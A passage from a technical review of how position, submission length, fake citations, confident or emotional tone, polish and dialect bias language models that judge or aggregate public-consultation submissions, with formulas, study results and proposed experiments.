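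Li and colleagues repeated the test on newer models. They placed the document with the answer first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last among 20 and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, scores for the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Part of each gap is due to chance, since the highest of five scores will exceed the lowest even if position has no effect. But chance would not explain why most of the models still did best at the two ends. The gaps shrank when DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering. In 38% of the cases where reasoning helped, the model without it had failed to reconcile documents that contradicted each other, as many submissions on a disputed question do.

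Results in English may not hold in other languages. The gap for DeepSeek-V4 rose to 6.2 points in Arabic, though GPT-5.2's was only 1.2. But when Li and colleagues moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by up to 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

Some recent tests found no dip in the middle. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found none when Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions about a very long input. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) also found none when Claude looked up experimental results by drug, target and type of test, even with 97.5% of its context window full. That paper suggests that such facts may be much easier to find than passages of prose, which can be relevant to a question in varying degrees, and a paragraph of opinion is more like those passages.

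A long input can make a model less accurate wherever the relevant text stands. Chroma Research tested 18 models in 2025, and all of them did worse as inputs grew, most steeply above 100,000 tokens, according to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026). Tokens are the pieces into which a model divides text, about one and a third per English word on average. A thousand paragraphs of 65 words, the average length in the Habermas Machine experiments, would come to nearly 90,000 tokens. At that size an aggregator might overlook submissions in every part of the list, a serious failure caused by the input's length rather than the submissions' positions.

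### Why the ends of a text can count for more

A language model takes account of context through attention. For every token it processes, it assigns a weight to each token it has read so far and combines their information in those proportions. Leaving out some details, the weight that token m gives to token n is

w(m, n) = exp(s(m, n)) / [exp(s(m, 1)) + exp(s(m, 2)) + … + exp(s(m, m))]

where s(m, n) is a score for how relevant n is to m. The weights add up to 1, so extra weight for one token leaves less for the rest. The exponential function also magnifies differences between scores. If one token scores 0.5 higher than another, it receives about 1.65 times the weight.

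The sum in the formula stops at m because attention in these models is causal, meaning that a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Each submission can therefore affect how the model processes later ones but not earlier ones. Models also tend to give a lot of weight to the opening tokens of an input whatever they contain, a tendency researchers call an attention sink. Both effects favour submissions near the start of the pile.

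The model also needs information about each token's position. Many models use rotary position embedding, which rotates the vectors that represent tokens by an angle that depends on their position, so that the score s(m, n) depends on the distance between the two tokens. Scores tend to fall as the distance grows. This can't fully explain the dip in the middle, although *The Cognitive Divergence* calls it the root cause. When the model begins to write its summary, the first submission is the farthest away, so falling scores alone would make it the weakest and the last submission the strongest. Something else must strengthen the beginning to produce a U, and causal attention and attention sinks could do this.

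Training also affects which positions a model handles best. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with Liu and colleagues' paper, describes models trained on tasks that made different demands on memory. Tasks that required information from anywhere in a long input produced primacy, tasks that depended mostly on recent information produced recency, and training on both produced the U. On this account, a model learns the dip because it suits the training tasks, and different training could reduce it. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) supports this. Hunyuan-A13B was weakest on passages 30% to 80% of the way through its input, and this weakness shrank with further training on long texts.

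*Lost in the Middle* also found weaker effects of position in models with an encoder, a component that reads the input in both directions. Yet BART, LED and PRIMERA have encoders, and position affected them the most in Olabisi and Agrawal's experiment. This may be because models often learn to summarise from news articles, which put the most important facts at the top. A model trained this way could learn to rely on the opening of a text even if its architecture gives the opening no advantage.

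### One model, three tasks

Three of these studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and got different results. It answered factual questions equally well wherever the answer appeared. As a judge, it had the second-largest net preference for one position among the 21 models Norman and colleagues checked. In Ma's study, its summaries of three articles leaned towards the first.

The task is probably the main reason for the difference. A factual question specifies what to look for, whereas a request for a summary leaves the model to choose among many points that would all fit. Position can influence that choice even if the model could have found every point when asked. Good results on retrieval tests are therefore weak evidence that an aggregator treats all positions alike. The choice of model also matters, because Ma happened to use one with an unusually strong preference as a judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro,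 from the same family, had a net preference of only 0.002, and Ma's experiment might well turn out differently with it.

The number of texts matters too. A 220-word overview of three articles has room for about 70 words on each, enough to measure a difference in emphasis. A 500-word summary of 1,000 comments has half a word for each, so the model can only report themes. If 300 people make the same point, it appears throughout the list and the effects of position average out, whereas a point that only one person makes appears in one place. If position matters in a large consultation, it should therefore matter most for unusual submissions, and averaging the scores of 20 neighbouring comments is a poor way to detect this.

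Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, provide some evidence that results for small inputs do not carry over to larger ones. They gave models two or four videos at once, asked for a separate summary of each and measured how much of a human description each summary covered. For two videos, their index of direction is

(C₂ − C₁) / (C₁ + C₂)

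where C₁ and C₂ are the coverage of the first and second video. With two short videos of household activities, GPT-5.4 scored −15%, a marked preference for the first, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored +18%. With four videos, a version of the index that weights all the positions gave only +1.9% and +2.5%. Each setting had just 27 groups of videos, so some of the change may be chance, and a separate summary for each video guarantees every input some space, which an aggregator does not.

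The same experiment shows that an index comparing early places with late ones can miss an effect of position, because it comes out near zero if both ends do equally well and the middle does badly. For one model, InternVL3.5-14B, the index was 0.07% on a set of leisure videos, even though coverage was 2.65 percentage points lower in the middle two places than at the ends. Vague summaries can also make a model look impartial. When GPT-5.4 favoured the first video, its summaries of the second were often generic, mentioning a pit stop or loose tyres, for example, but not that someone was changing the tyres. If both summaries had been that vague, the index would have been close to zero. A consensus statement that leaves out everyone's specific reasons would likewise show no effect of position, even though it would represent the submissions poorly.

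### Neglect of a place or neglect of a view

A submission may be missing from a summary because of where it stood or because few people share its view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found clear evidence of the second cause. The researchers compared people who considered themselves a minority with everyone else, and also looked for opinions that were unusual in content. They turned each opinion into a numerical vector and calculated its local outlier factor, which compares the density of opinions around its nearest neighbours with the density around the opinion itself. A value of 2 means that the density around the neighbours is about twice as high. On tariffs, the researchers counted the 10% of opinions with the highest values within each stance as unusual, including one that argued that tariffs help to restart conversations about race.

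Across all ten questions, with 300 opinions each, summaries represented the unusual opinions less well than the others, by an average of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the gap was about 0.001, so group size doesn't explain it. On the two questions where both methods were used, the unusual opinions overlapped by less than 10% with those of people who considered themselves a minority. Position could explain the gap only if unusual opinions tended to appear in worse positions, and no position was consistently worse in the test with 500 and 1,000 comments.

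The tweets show both kinds of neglect. BART's summaries represented any group well when its tweets came first, and mixing the tweets removed the difference. Claude's summaries were least similar to the African-American tweets in every order, including the mixed one, so position wasn't the cause and shuffling would not have helped. The gap in similarity, 0.05 to 0.06, might reflect only the summaries' standard English, or it might mean that Claude left out more of the African-American tweets' content.

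A researcher could separate the two problems in a consultation by testing one unusual submission and one common one, each at the beginning, in the middle and at the end of the same pile. Suppose the common submission scores 0.58 everywhere. If the unusual one scores 0.50 everywhere, the model neglects the view regardless of position. If it scores 0.56 at the beginning, 0.46 in the middle and 0.54 at the end, the average gap is about 0.06, but most of the loss in the middle is due to position. The second pattern would be compatible with the flat averages for 1,000 comments, since most of those comments repeated others.

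If the organiser keeps submissions in order of arrival, the effects of position and viewpoint can also be hard to separate. People who hear about a consultation late, perhaps because they don't follow the news or don't read the language of the announcement well, may share views that are rare among those who replied early. Their submissions would then be together near the end of the pile. If the summary left them out, the organiser couldn't tell from the summary whether this was because of their position or their views, and would have to run the same submissions again in a different order to find out.

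## Does a longer submission count for more?

Submitters decide how much to write, though they rarely know where their text will appear in the order. Language-model judges have often chosen the longer of two answers even when it was no better, which researchers call verbosity bias. There is much less evidence on whether a model that aggregates submissions gives longer ones more weight.

### Padding an answer

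Researchers test for verbosity bias by having a model rewrite an answer at greater length and asking a judge to compare the two versions. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the rewriting model had to make solutions to maths problems at least two to three times longer "while keeping the same answer", explaining each step thoroughly and adding context. A reader might reasonably value the extra explanation even though the final number is the same, so preferring the longer version isn't necessarily a mistake.

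*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes mixed findings from earlier research. One 2024 analysis found that longer answers won comparisons mainly because they contained more information. Another study found that GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong, a preference that extra information can't justify.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known correction for length dates from 2024 and applies to AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots with a language-model judge. Each chatbot answers the same 805 instructions. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer and gives the probability that the chatbot's is better. The chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's designers randomised the order of the answers but originally did not adjust for length, because people had shown a similar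 preference for longer answers.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the AlpacaEval benchmark was easy to game through answer length. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they asked for concise answers. They also proposed a three-step correction.

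1. Collect the judge's verdicts on a chatbot's answers, along with the lengths of both answers in each pair.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the verdicts:

   P(chatbot wins) = logistic(M + φ · tanh(d / σ) + I)

M is the general difference in quality between the chatbot and the baseline, and the term I adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The difference in length is d, its standard deviation is σ, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer adds little to the length term. Setting that term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities gives an estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

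For example, suppose that M is −0.4, φ is 1, I is 0 and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or about 0.76. It raises the chatbot's probability of winning from 40% to 59%, so the chatbot would usually win despite giving the worse answer.

After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed versions. The chatbot ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction created a new way to cheat. When Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters, its raw win rate was 3.7% but its corrected rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. Penalising large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

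The method also needs both long and short answers from every chatbot, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If a chatbot writes only long answers, the regression has little basis for estimating how the chatbot would do with short ones. The same difficulty would arise in a consultation, where each person usually sends one text. An aggregator's output is also harder to adjust afterwards than AlpacaEval's scores, because it is a text.

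### Current judges

Two studies from 2026 tested the same five judges and got very different results. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs of answers in which the longer version was about 2.8 times as long as the shorter and a fair judge would declare a tie. Its score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Norman and colleagues used unaltered MT-Bench answers and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict.

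| Judge | Preference for the padded answer (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, so length explained at most about 0.01% of the variation in verdicts. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that MT-Bench answers come from different chatbots and often differ in quality, so the judge has more than length to compare. In Soumik's pairs, length is almost the only difference, so even a mild preference for length can decide the verdict. A low correlation could also hide a bias towards length if the longer MT-Bench answers were slightly worse, but the two effects are unlikely to have cancelled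 out so closely for all 21 judges.

With only 50 pairs, the standard error of Soumik's scores could be as high as 0.14. The preferences of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clear, but the other three scores could be due to chance. A further 25 pairs compared complete answers with truncated ones, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So the judges that didn't reward padding still usually chose the longer answer when it contained more. Neither study included a model released after March 2026. Norman and colleagues used a single set of judging instructions and warn against concluding that verbosity bias is solved.

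Some models now seem biased towards brevity. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Four of them picked the correct maths solution more often when it was the concise one. For one based on Llama 8B, accuracy was 81.2% when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. The exception, based on DeBERTa, scored 49.5% when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. The Habermas Machine also uses a reward model to choose between drafts, but a length bias there would favour longer drafts, not the people who sent longer submissions.

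### Words, points and repetition

A limited search found no study that lengthens a submission without changing its content and measures the effect on a consensus statement. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* varied how many opinions the models read but did not test the effect of each opinion's length. What follows is therefore reasoning about how aggregators work, with invented numbers.

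Suppose nine people each write 50 words and make two points, and a tenth writes 600 words and makes twelve. All 30 points are different. The tenth person is 10% of the group but supplies 57% of the words and 40% of the points.

Because a model's attention weights add up to 1, a submission with more words could take a larger share of them. If every token were equally relevant, the long submission would get 57% of the weight. If each of its tokens had a relevance score 0.5 lower than those in the short submissions, perhaps because many were filler, its share would fall to 45%. Its scores would need to be about 2.5 lower for its share to match the writer's 10% share of the group. These shares are not estimates of influence, because a model can attend closely to a paragraph and still leave it out of the statement.

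Making more points could help even if the model ignored length. If it picked five of the 30 points at random, there would be a 94% chance that at least one came from the long submission, compared with 31% for any given short one. But a model looking for common ground shouldn't pick at random. If the nine short submissions all made the same two points and the long one made twelve different points, a good consensus statement might include none of the twelve. Extra points should help more when the organiser asks for a list of concerns.

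If a longer submission counts for more because it makes more points, that is an effect of its substance rather than its form. But a model that extracts claims from submissions can also turn one point into several. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations and used a language model to split them into separate claims. The model extracted five claims from an American Civil Liberties Union comment on a privacy rule for government employees. One was that the rule risked violating the Fourth Amendment, and another was that it showed further disregard for employees' constitutional rights. A person might well count those as one claim. Longer submissions create more opportunities for this double counting.

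Repetition could have a similar effect. If one person gives the same reason six times, a model that reads all the submissions in one prompt may treat it as more widely held than it is, especially if the boundaries between submissions are unclear. Extracting reasons from each submission separately makes repetition easier to remove, because software can delete duplicates from one person's record, but it will miss them if the model words the same reason differently each time. Spangher and colleagues merge near-identical comments before extracting claims. This addresses a different tactic, sending the same text many times, which makes the group look larger, and it doesn't remove repetition within a comment.

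### Three ways of dividing the space

An aggregator could weight the ten submissions by words, points or people. The table shows how each method would divide a 200-word statement among them.

| Weight by | Share of the 600-word writer | Share of each 50-word writer | Space for the 600-word writer | Space for each 50-word writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 57% | 4.8% | 114 words | 10 words |
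| Points | 40% | 6.7% | 80 words | 13 words |
| People | 10% | 10% | 20 words | 20 words |

The choice could also change which side appears to have won. Suppose that six of the short submissions support compulsory voting, while the other three and the long one oppose it. Support is then 60% if counted by person, 40% by point and 29% by word. Few organisers would deliberately weight opinions by words, but if the prompt doesn't mention weighting, the result depends on the model's default behaviour.

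Organisers could count stances by person and list each distinct reason once, however many people gave it. The long submission would then supply 40% of the reasons and one of the ten stances.

Splitting the submissions into batches changes the shares again. Suppose the organiser makes two batches of five, the model weights submissions by word count within each batch, and the two batch summaries count equally. The long submission has 75% of the words in its batch, so its final share is 37.5%, down from 57%. But the other four people in its batch get only 3.1% each, while the five in the other batch get 10% each. Batching therefore limits the long submission's influence on the whole statement, but leaves the people who happen to share its batch with less influence than those in the other batch.

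### When length is a disadvantage

A long submission may also lose more of its content, even if the statement gives everyone equal space. If each person gets 20 words, the tenth person's twelve points get fewer than two words each, while each of the other people's points gets ten. The model would have to drop most of the twelve or merge them into something vague, such as "practical concerns about enforcement".

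Some of a long submission may never reach the model. If the software cuts each text after 200 words, and the twelve points are evenly spread, only four remain. The tenth person's share falls to 31% of the words and 18% of the points. A submitter who spends the first 200 words on a personal story could lose every argument that follows. With an announced length cap, submitters can instead choose what to leave out.

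Whether length looks like an advantage therefore depends on what a researcher measures. A long submission is more likely to have at least one point in the statement, but a smaller proportion of its points may be included. Spangher and colleagues observed a similar pattern when language models wrote comments on proposed rules. When GPT-4o-mini wrote in several roles, it produced nearly four times as many claims, and the share of real commenters' claims that it matched rose from 27% to 54%. The share of its own claims that matched a real one stayed at about 21%, so the increase came from writing more claims.

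### Weighting in DOCKET

That experiment also shows how an attempt to weight everyone equally can fail. Spangher and colleagues had each model write comments in seven roles, including a law firm, a labour union and an individual member of the public. They prompted each role once per set of proposed rules and pooled the results, intending to give each role a seventh of the weight. But the number of claims varied with the models' output. The law-firm role usually produced 15 to 30 and the individual role 10 to 20, so law firms had more influence on the pooled results. At the midpoints of those ranges, one law firm counts as much as one and a half individuals. The comments are simulated, so these figures describe what models write in the role of a law firm, not how much real law firms write.

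Spangher and colleagues describe three alternatives:

- Weighting by population gives each role the same share as it has among real commenters. They estimate that individuals would then have about 60% of the weight.
- Weighting by provision uses the mix of real commenters on each part of a rule, so law firms would count for more on the parts that attract lawyers.
- Normalising the number of claims gives every role the same number, so writing more no longer increases a role's influence.

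Whether equal weight goes to each type of author or to each person can matter far more than the number of claims. Spangher and colleagues sorted about 8.3 million real comments by type of author. About 7.7 million came from individuals and only about 4,000 from law firms. Giving law firms a seventh of the weight would increase their influence nearly 300-fold compared with counting each comment equally. Normalising the number of claims has a drawback too. If each person in the ten-person example could contribute only two points, the tenth person would have 10% of the points, but somebody would have to choose which two of that person's twelve points to keep.

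Among the real comments, longer ones seem to get more attention from government agencies. For the rules used in the experiment, agencies responded to 17% of medium-length and long comments that weren't form letters, compared with 6.5% of all comments. Length itself may not be the reason, because longer comments probably contain more evidence and the 6.5% includes form letters.

### The experiment needed

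To find out whether length itself matters to an aggregator, a researcher could vary words and points separately, as with the compulsory-voting paragraph, in one submission out of ten and leave the other nine unchanged:

| Version | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 | Two points |
| Padded | 600 | The same two points, each made once |
| Repeated | 600 | The same two points, each made six times |
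| Terse | 50 | Twelve points, including the original two |
| Full | 600 | The same twelve points |

Comparing the repeated version with the padded one would show whether repetition has any effect beyond that of the extra words. If the original two points appeared in the output less often with the terse version than with the plain one, the additional points would be crowding them out. The full version would show whether more words help the model take in twelve points.

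The test needs a fixed output length, since a longer statement has room for more points, as well as the usual repeated runs in shuffled order. Padding all ten submissions equally would also be useful. If padding one submission helps its author but padding all of them changes nothing, the advantage comes from being longer than the others.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* provides much of the material for such a test, including opinions and a scoring model. The researcher should score every output against the plain version of the opinion, so that padding alone cannot change the score. Groups of 300 would need a separate test, because a 600-word submission would supply only about 4% of the words if everyone else wrote 50.

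## Do expert-sounding, polished or emotional submissions carry more weight?

The formal version of the compulsory-voting paragraph is longer than the terse one, but it is also calm and polished, and its writer claims twenty years' experience. Any of these might influence a model without giving it another reason to oppose fines. Most of the evidence comes from judges, though Gudiño-Rosero's consensus experiment did vary the rhetoric of a submission. Its texts were attacks, and at least some also made demands of the model, so the effect of tone alone is hard to isolate.

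### Fake references and expert labels

References and credentials often accompany careful claims in training text, so models could learn to treat them as signs of reliability.

Chen and colleagues showed in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) that invented citations could make models' judgments less accurate. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues tested six models as judges on 150 pairs of answers. They had GPT-4 add an invented reference to one answer in each pair, then recorded how often the judge changed its choice. In a separate test of 500 pairs of answers to factual questions, a model rewrote one answer in each pair in an emotional tone. The judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some choices changed even when the pair stayed the same. The table shows the share of choices that changed.

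| Judge | With a fake reference | Unaltered repeat | With an emotional tone | Unaltered repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% | 34.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% | 30.1% | 0.2% |
| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% | 32.1% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2 | 22.1% | 9.6% | 34.9% | 0.6% |

The fake reference clearly affected ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Qwen2. It had almost no effect beyond chance on GPT-4-Turbo, and with only 150 pairs, Claude 3.5's five-point gap could also be due to chance. The figures count changes in either direction, but Ye and colleagues report that judges gave citations as a reason for preferring an answer. Web addresses had less effect than invented books and quotations.

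*The Silent Judge* (2025) had language models judge the same pairs of answers twice, with only the labels swapped. The models most favoured answers labelled as an expert's, followed by those labelled as a human's, a language model's and of unknown origin. On creative writing, swapping the "human" and "language model" labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points and a Gemini model's by 22. GPT-4o also favoured texts labelled 2025 over texts labelled 1950, again by 16 points.

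Models seem to respond to the presence of a citation more than to its quality. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with a real citation, an invented one or none. Both kinds of citation made the models produce more false statements. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. The prestige of the publication and the demographics suggested by the author's name made hardly any difference. Claims about law were fairly resistant to the effect. The task involved neither judging nor aggregating submissions.

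The first two experiments tested judging, where authority can only affect whether an answer wins. An aggregator could also repeat the credential in its output. For example, the group's statement might begin, "People with experience of running elections warn that fines would fall on the poor." This would give one member's reason more authority than the others, even if it got no more words.

### Confident and hesitant wording

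Confident wording helps persuade people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude was more persuasive than people with an incentive to persuade, and its greater use of words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" statistically explained part of its advantage. People tend to assume that confident speakers know more, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Developers often train models on people's ratings, so the models could acquire the same tendency.

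*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a way to test this in LLM judges. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to factual questions to express certainty, with phrases such as "I am confident that", or doubt. They chose the phrases in proportion to how often models use them. People then marked whether each answer was correct and edited the rewrites to sound natural. One answer named James Watson and Francis Crick as the first to propose an accurate model of DNA. A judge asked only whether that is correct should give the confident, plain and hesitant versions the same mark.

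An aggregator shouldn't always treat hesitant and confident versions of a submission alike, since hesitation can be part of the submitter's stance. Hesitation could reasonably weaken the wording of a reason in the aggregator's statement, but it shouldn't make the reason disappear. A researcher should therefore record separately whether the reason appears and how strongly it is worded. This matters for the self-described minorities in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, who often wrote hesitantly.

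### Emotional tone

Emotion had a larger effect than fake references on five of the six model judges that Ye and colleagues tested. The judges almost always repeated their choices when they saw the same factual pairs unaltered, but most changed about a third of their choices after one answer was rewritten to sound emotional. The emotion usually counted against the answer, as judges chose the better answer less often when it was the one rewritten and more often when the worse answer was. Fear did the most harm and cheerfulness the least.

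These results may not generalize well to political opinions, because emotion is out of place in a factual answer. In one of the study's examples, a comparison of two numbers "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". A judge could reasonably count this against an answer. But fear of losing a week's wages to a fine is relevant to a debate about compulsory voting.

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) tested arguments instead. The researchers used a model to change an argument's emotional intensity while keeping its meaning, and asked people how convincing each version was. In over half of the cases emotion made no difference, and where it did, it helped more often than it hurt. Language models showed broadly the same pattern but were poor at reproducing individual people's responses. The persuasion experiment with Claude also found no significant effect of emotional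 content. These studies suggest that the effect of an emotional tone depends on whether the task makes emotion relevant.

An emotional submission may also lose content when a model paraphrases it for aggregation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) observes that deliberative forums often favour formal reasoning and proposes using language models to turn personal stories into structured arguments. That could help people whose stories would otherwise count for little. But if a submitter describes a neighbour who skipped meals to pay a fine, and the model's statement mentions only "concerns about affordability", it omits the evidence as well as the emotion.

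### A shared taste for model-written prose

Polish has produced some of the largest differences between models and people. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, showed five models two descriptions of each of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, one written by a person and the other by a model. The models saw each pair in both orders and chose which item to buy or recommend, not which text was better written. Human research assistants made the same choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the model-written description.

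| Items | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Research papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The product result is the most informative. GPT-4 reduced each human advert to a list of features, and the models wrote their descriptions from that list and the product's title, so both texts drew on the same facts. For films, the models received only the title and year, so they may have described the plot differently. People also preferred GPT-4's descriptions of papers and films, so the models may have preferred them partly because they were better written. Only 13 assistants took part in the human comparison, with six judging each set of items.

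Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to find out whether each model preferred its own writing. The regression was

y(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + γ·[i = j] + error

where y is how often model j chose model i's text over the human one. The constant is μ, a is the general appeal of model i's writing, b is model j's general preference for model-written text, and γ is the extra preference when the two models are the same. Across the three sets of items, γ was 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. Any preference for a model's own prose was therefore small. Every model chose the product with GPT-4's description between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin's company sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, a conflict of interest that the paper declares, but the counts behind the analysis are public.

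A possible explanation is that models favour text they can easily predict. Żatuchin cites research by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that model judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity (text the model predicts well), whoever had written it. Models trained on similar material will tend to be good at predicting the same fluent, conventional prose, so a submitter who drafts with one company's chatbot could gain an advantage with another company's aggregator.

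Laurito and colleagues call the cost of access to a good model a possible "gate tax" on people who need one to compete. In a consultation, it would disadvantage people who can't afford such a model, don't know how to use it or would rather write for themselves. Żatuchin's review cites another study in which Gemini, GPT and Claude search systems shared about 80% of their preferences for web content, so shared preferences probably aren't limited to the five older models in this experiment, released in 2023 or 2024.

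All of this evidence comes from models choosing between items. Two other experiments that Żatuchin discusses are closer to aggregation, because a model had to use several texts to write an answer. In one, models preferred their own text when the prompt concerned style but not when they had to use texts as sources of facts. This suggests an instruction to extract people's reasons could weaken the advantage of polish. In the other, by Tan and colleagues (2024), models that received one retrieved text and one model-written text relied more on the model-written one, especially if they had written it themselves. But a model's own text usually matches the answer the model would give without the texts, so either that agreement or style could explain the result.

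Drafting with a model can also change the substance of a submission. When Spangher and colleagues had models write comments on proposed regulations, 60% of the claims were about procedure, compared with 16% in real people's comments. Only 0.8% of the models' claims came from personal experience. The models were writing from scratch in assumed roles, so a model editing a real person's paragraph would probably preserve more of its substance. Still, the editing could remove the personal story that made the submission worth reading.

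### Dialect and second-language writing

People can partly choose how polished their writing is, but they can't easily change the dialect they grew up with or write fluently in a language they are still learning. Sociolinguists study reactions to dialect with the matched-guise technique, in which people hear the same content in different dialects and describe the speaker. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), comparing texts in African American English and standard American English without mentioning race. The models associated writers of African American English with more negative traits, such as laziness, and the dialect also affected decisions about people. Larger models and training on human feedback did not solve the problem.

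*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intended meaning in the two dialects. Three models rated the tweets for 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and articulation. The study measured the gap with Cohen's d, which is the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. When the models rated each tweet separately, d for articulation was between 0.59 and 0.69 in favour of standard English, a moderate effect, while d for determination was below 0.2.

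The gap generally grew when a model received both versions side by side. DeepSeek-V3's average d rose by 52%, although further tests on other Llama models found less consistent increases. This result may also apply to an aggregator that takes all submissions in one prompt, since it too receives different dialects side by side. However, the models were rating traits, and an aggregator could rate someone as inarticulate and still report their reasons accurately.

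Priest's study of consumer complaints suggests that such associations need not greatly affect decisions when the task focuses on facts. Complaints in older, college-educated or higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies, but on the main test set no gap in the rate of payments exceeded half a percentage point. For GPT-4o-mini, the education and class gaps were associated mainly with vocabulary, grammar and politeness, and the education gap was larger where the style was easy to recognise. Here too, the models judged each complaint separately. The styles were also model-generated imitations, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that synthetic dialect understates the effect of real dialect.

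That paper also shows that a model can alter dialect in its own writing. After text in African American English, such as "But I ain't doing no dishes", all six models tested tended to continue in standard English. The dialect's grammar influenced this more than its other features did. Most organisers probably want their statement in standard English, so the change of dialect is an error only if the model misreads the grammar and changes the meaning.

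Second-language writing needs a slightly different test, because mistakes can make a text harder to understand. *Style over Substance?*, the study of research papers in native-like and non-native-like English, found almost no average difference in acceptance, but long research papers give a reader much more context than short opinions do. *Lost in Translation* (2026) grades writing from 4 down to 1 for vocabulary, grammar and spelling. At level 3, grammar mistakes rarely prevent understanding, whereas at level 2 they sometimes obscure the meaning. Comparing levels 4 and 3 would therefore come close to isolating the effect of form. A drop in weight at level 2 might only mean that the aggregator couldn't tell what the person thought, which is still a problem for the person but needs a different remedy, such as letting people write in their first language.

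That remedy has its own risk, because models may summarise some languages less faithfully than others. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examines this in debate summarisation, which is an aggregation task. Its standard is that a summary should not systematically favour speakers because of their language, party or when they speak.

Transcribing spoken submissions can introduce errors before the aggregator receives any text. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, a tool that uses speech recognition to transcribe comments at council meetings and then summarises them. Earlier research found that speech recognition makes substantially more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers. It can also invent words during long silences. VoicesView cuts out segments without speech and links its summaries to the recordings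 so residents can check what people said.

### Predicting the votes of less articulate people

Dialect and fluency could also affect the Habermas Machine's simulated election, because its reward model may predict the votes of less articulate people less accurately. Tessler and colleagues raise this concern and argue that fairness requires the predictions to be equally accurate for everyone, much as an election requires a ballot that everyone can understand.

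A simple calculation shows how such mistakes would reduce a person's influence. In each of the Schulze method's pairwise comparisons, a person's vote goes to the right statement if the model predicts their preference correctly, and to the other if it doesn't. With a probability p of a correct prediction, the person's average contribution to the margin for their preferred statement is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

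of a full vote. A person whose preferences the model predicts correctly 90% of the time has 0.8 of a vote. At 60% accuracy, this falls to 0.2, so the first person has four times the influence of the second. Neither would notice, because both have one vote in the simulated election. Systematic mistakes could be worse still. If the model wrongly assumed that everyone who wrote in a certain dialect opposed a policy, the errors would not cancel out across a large group.

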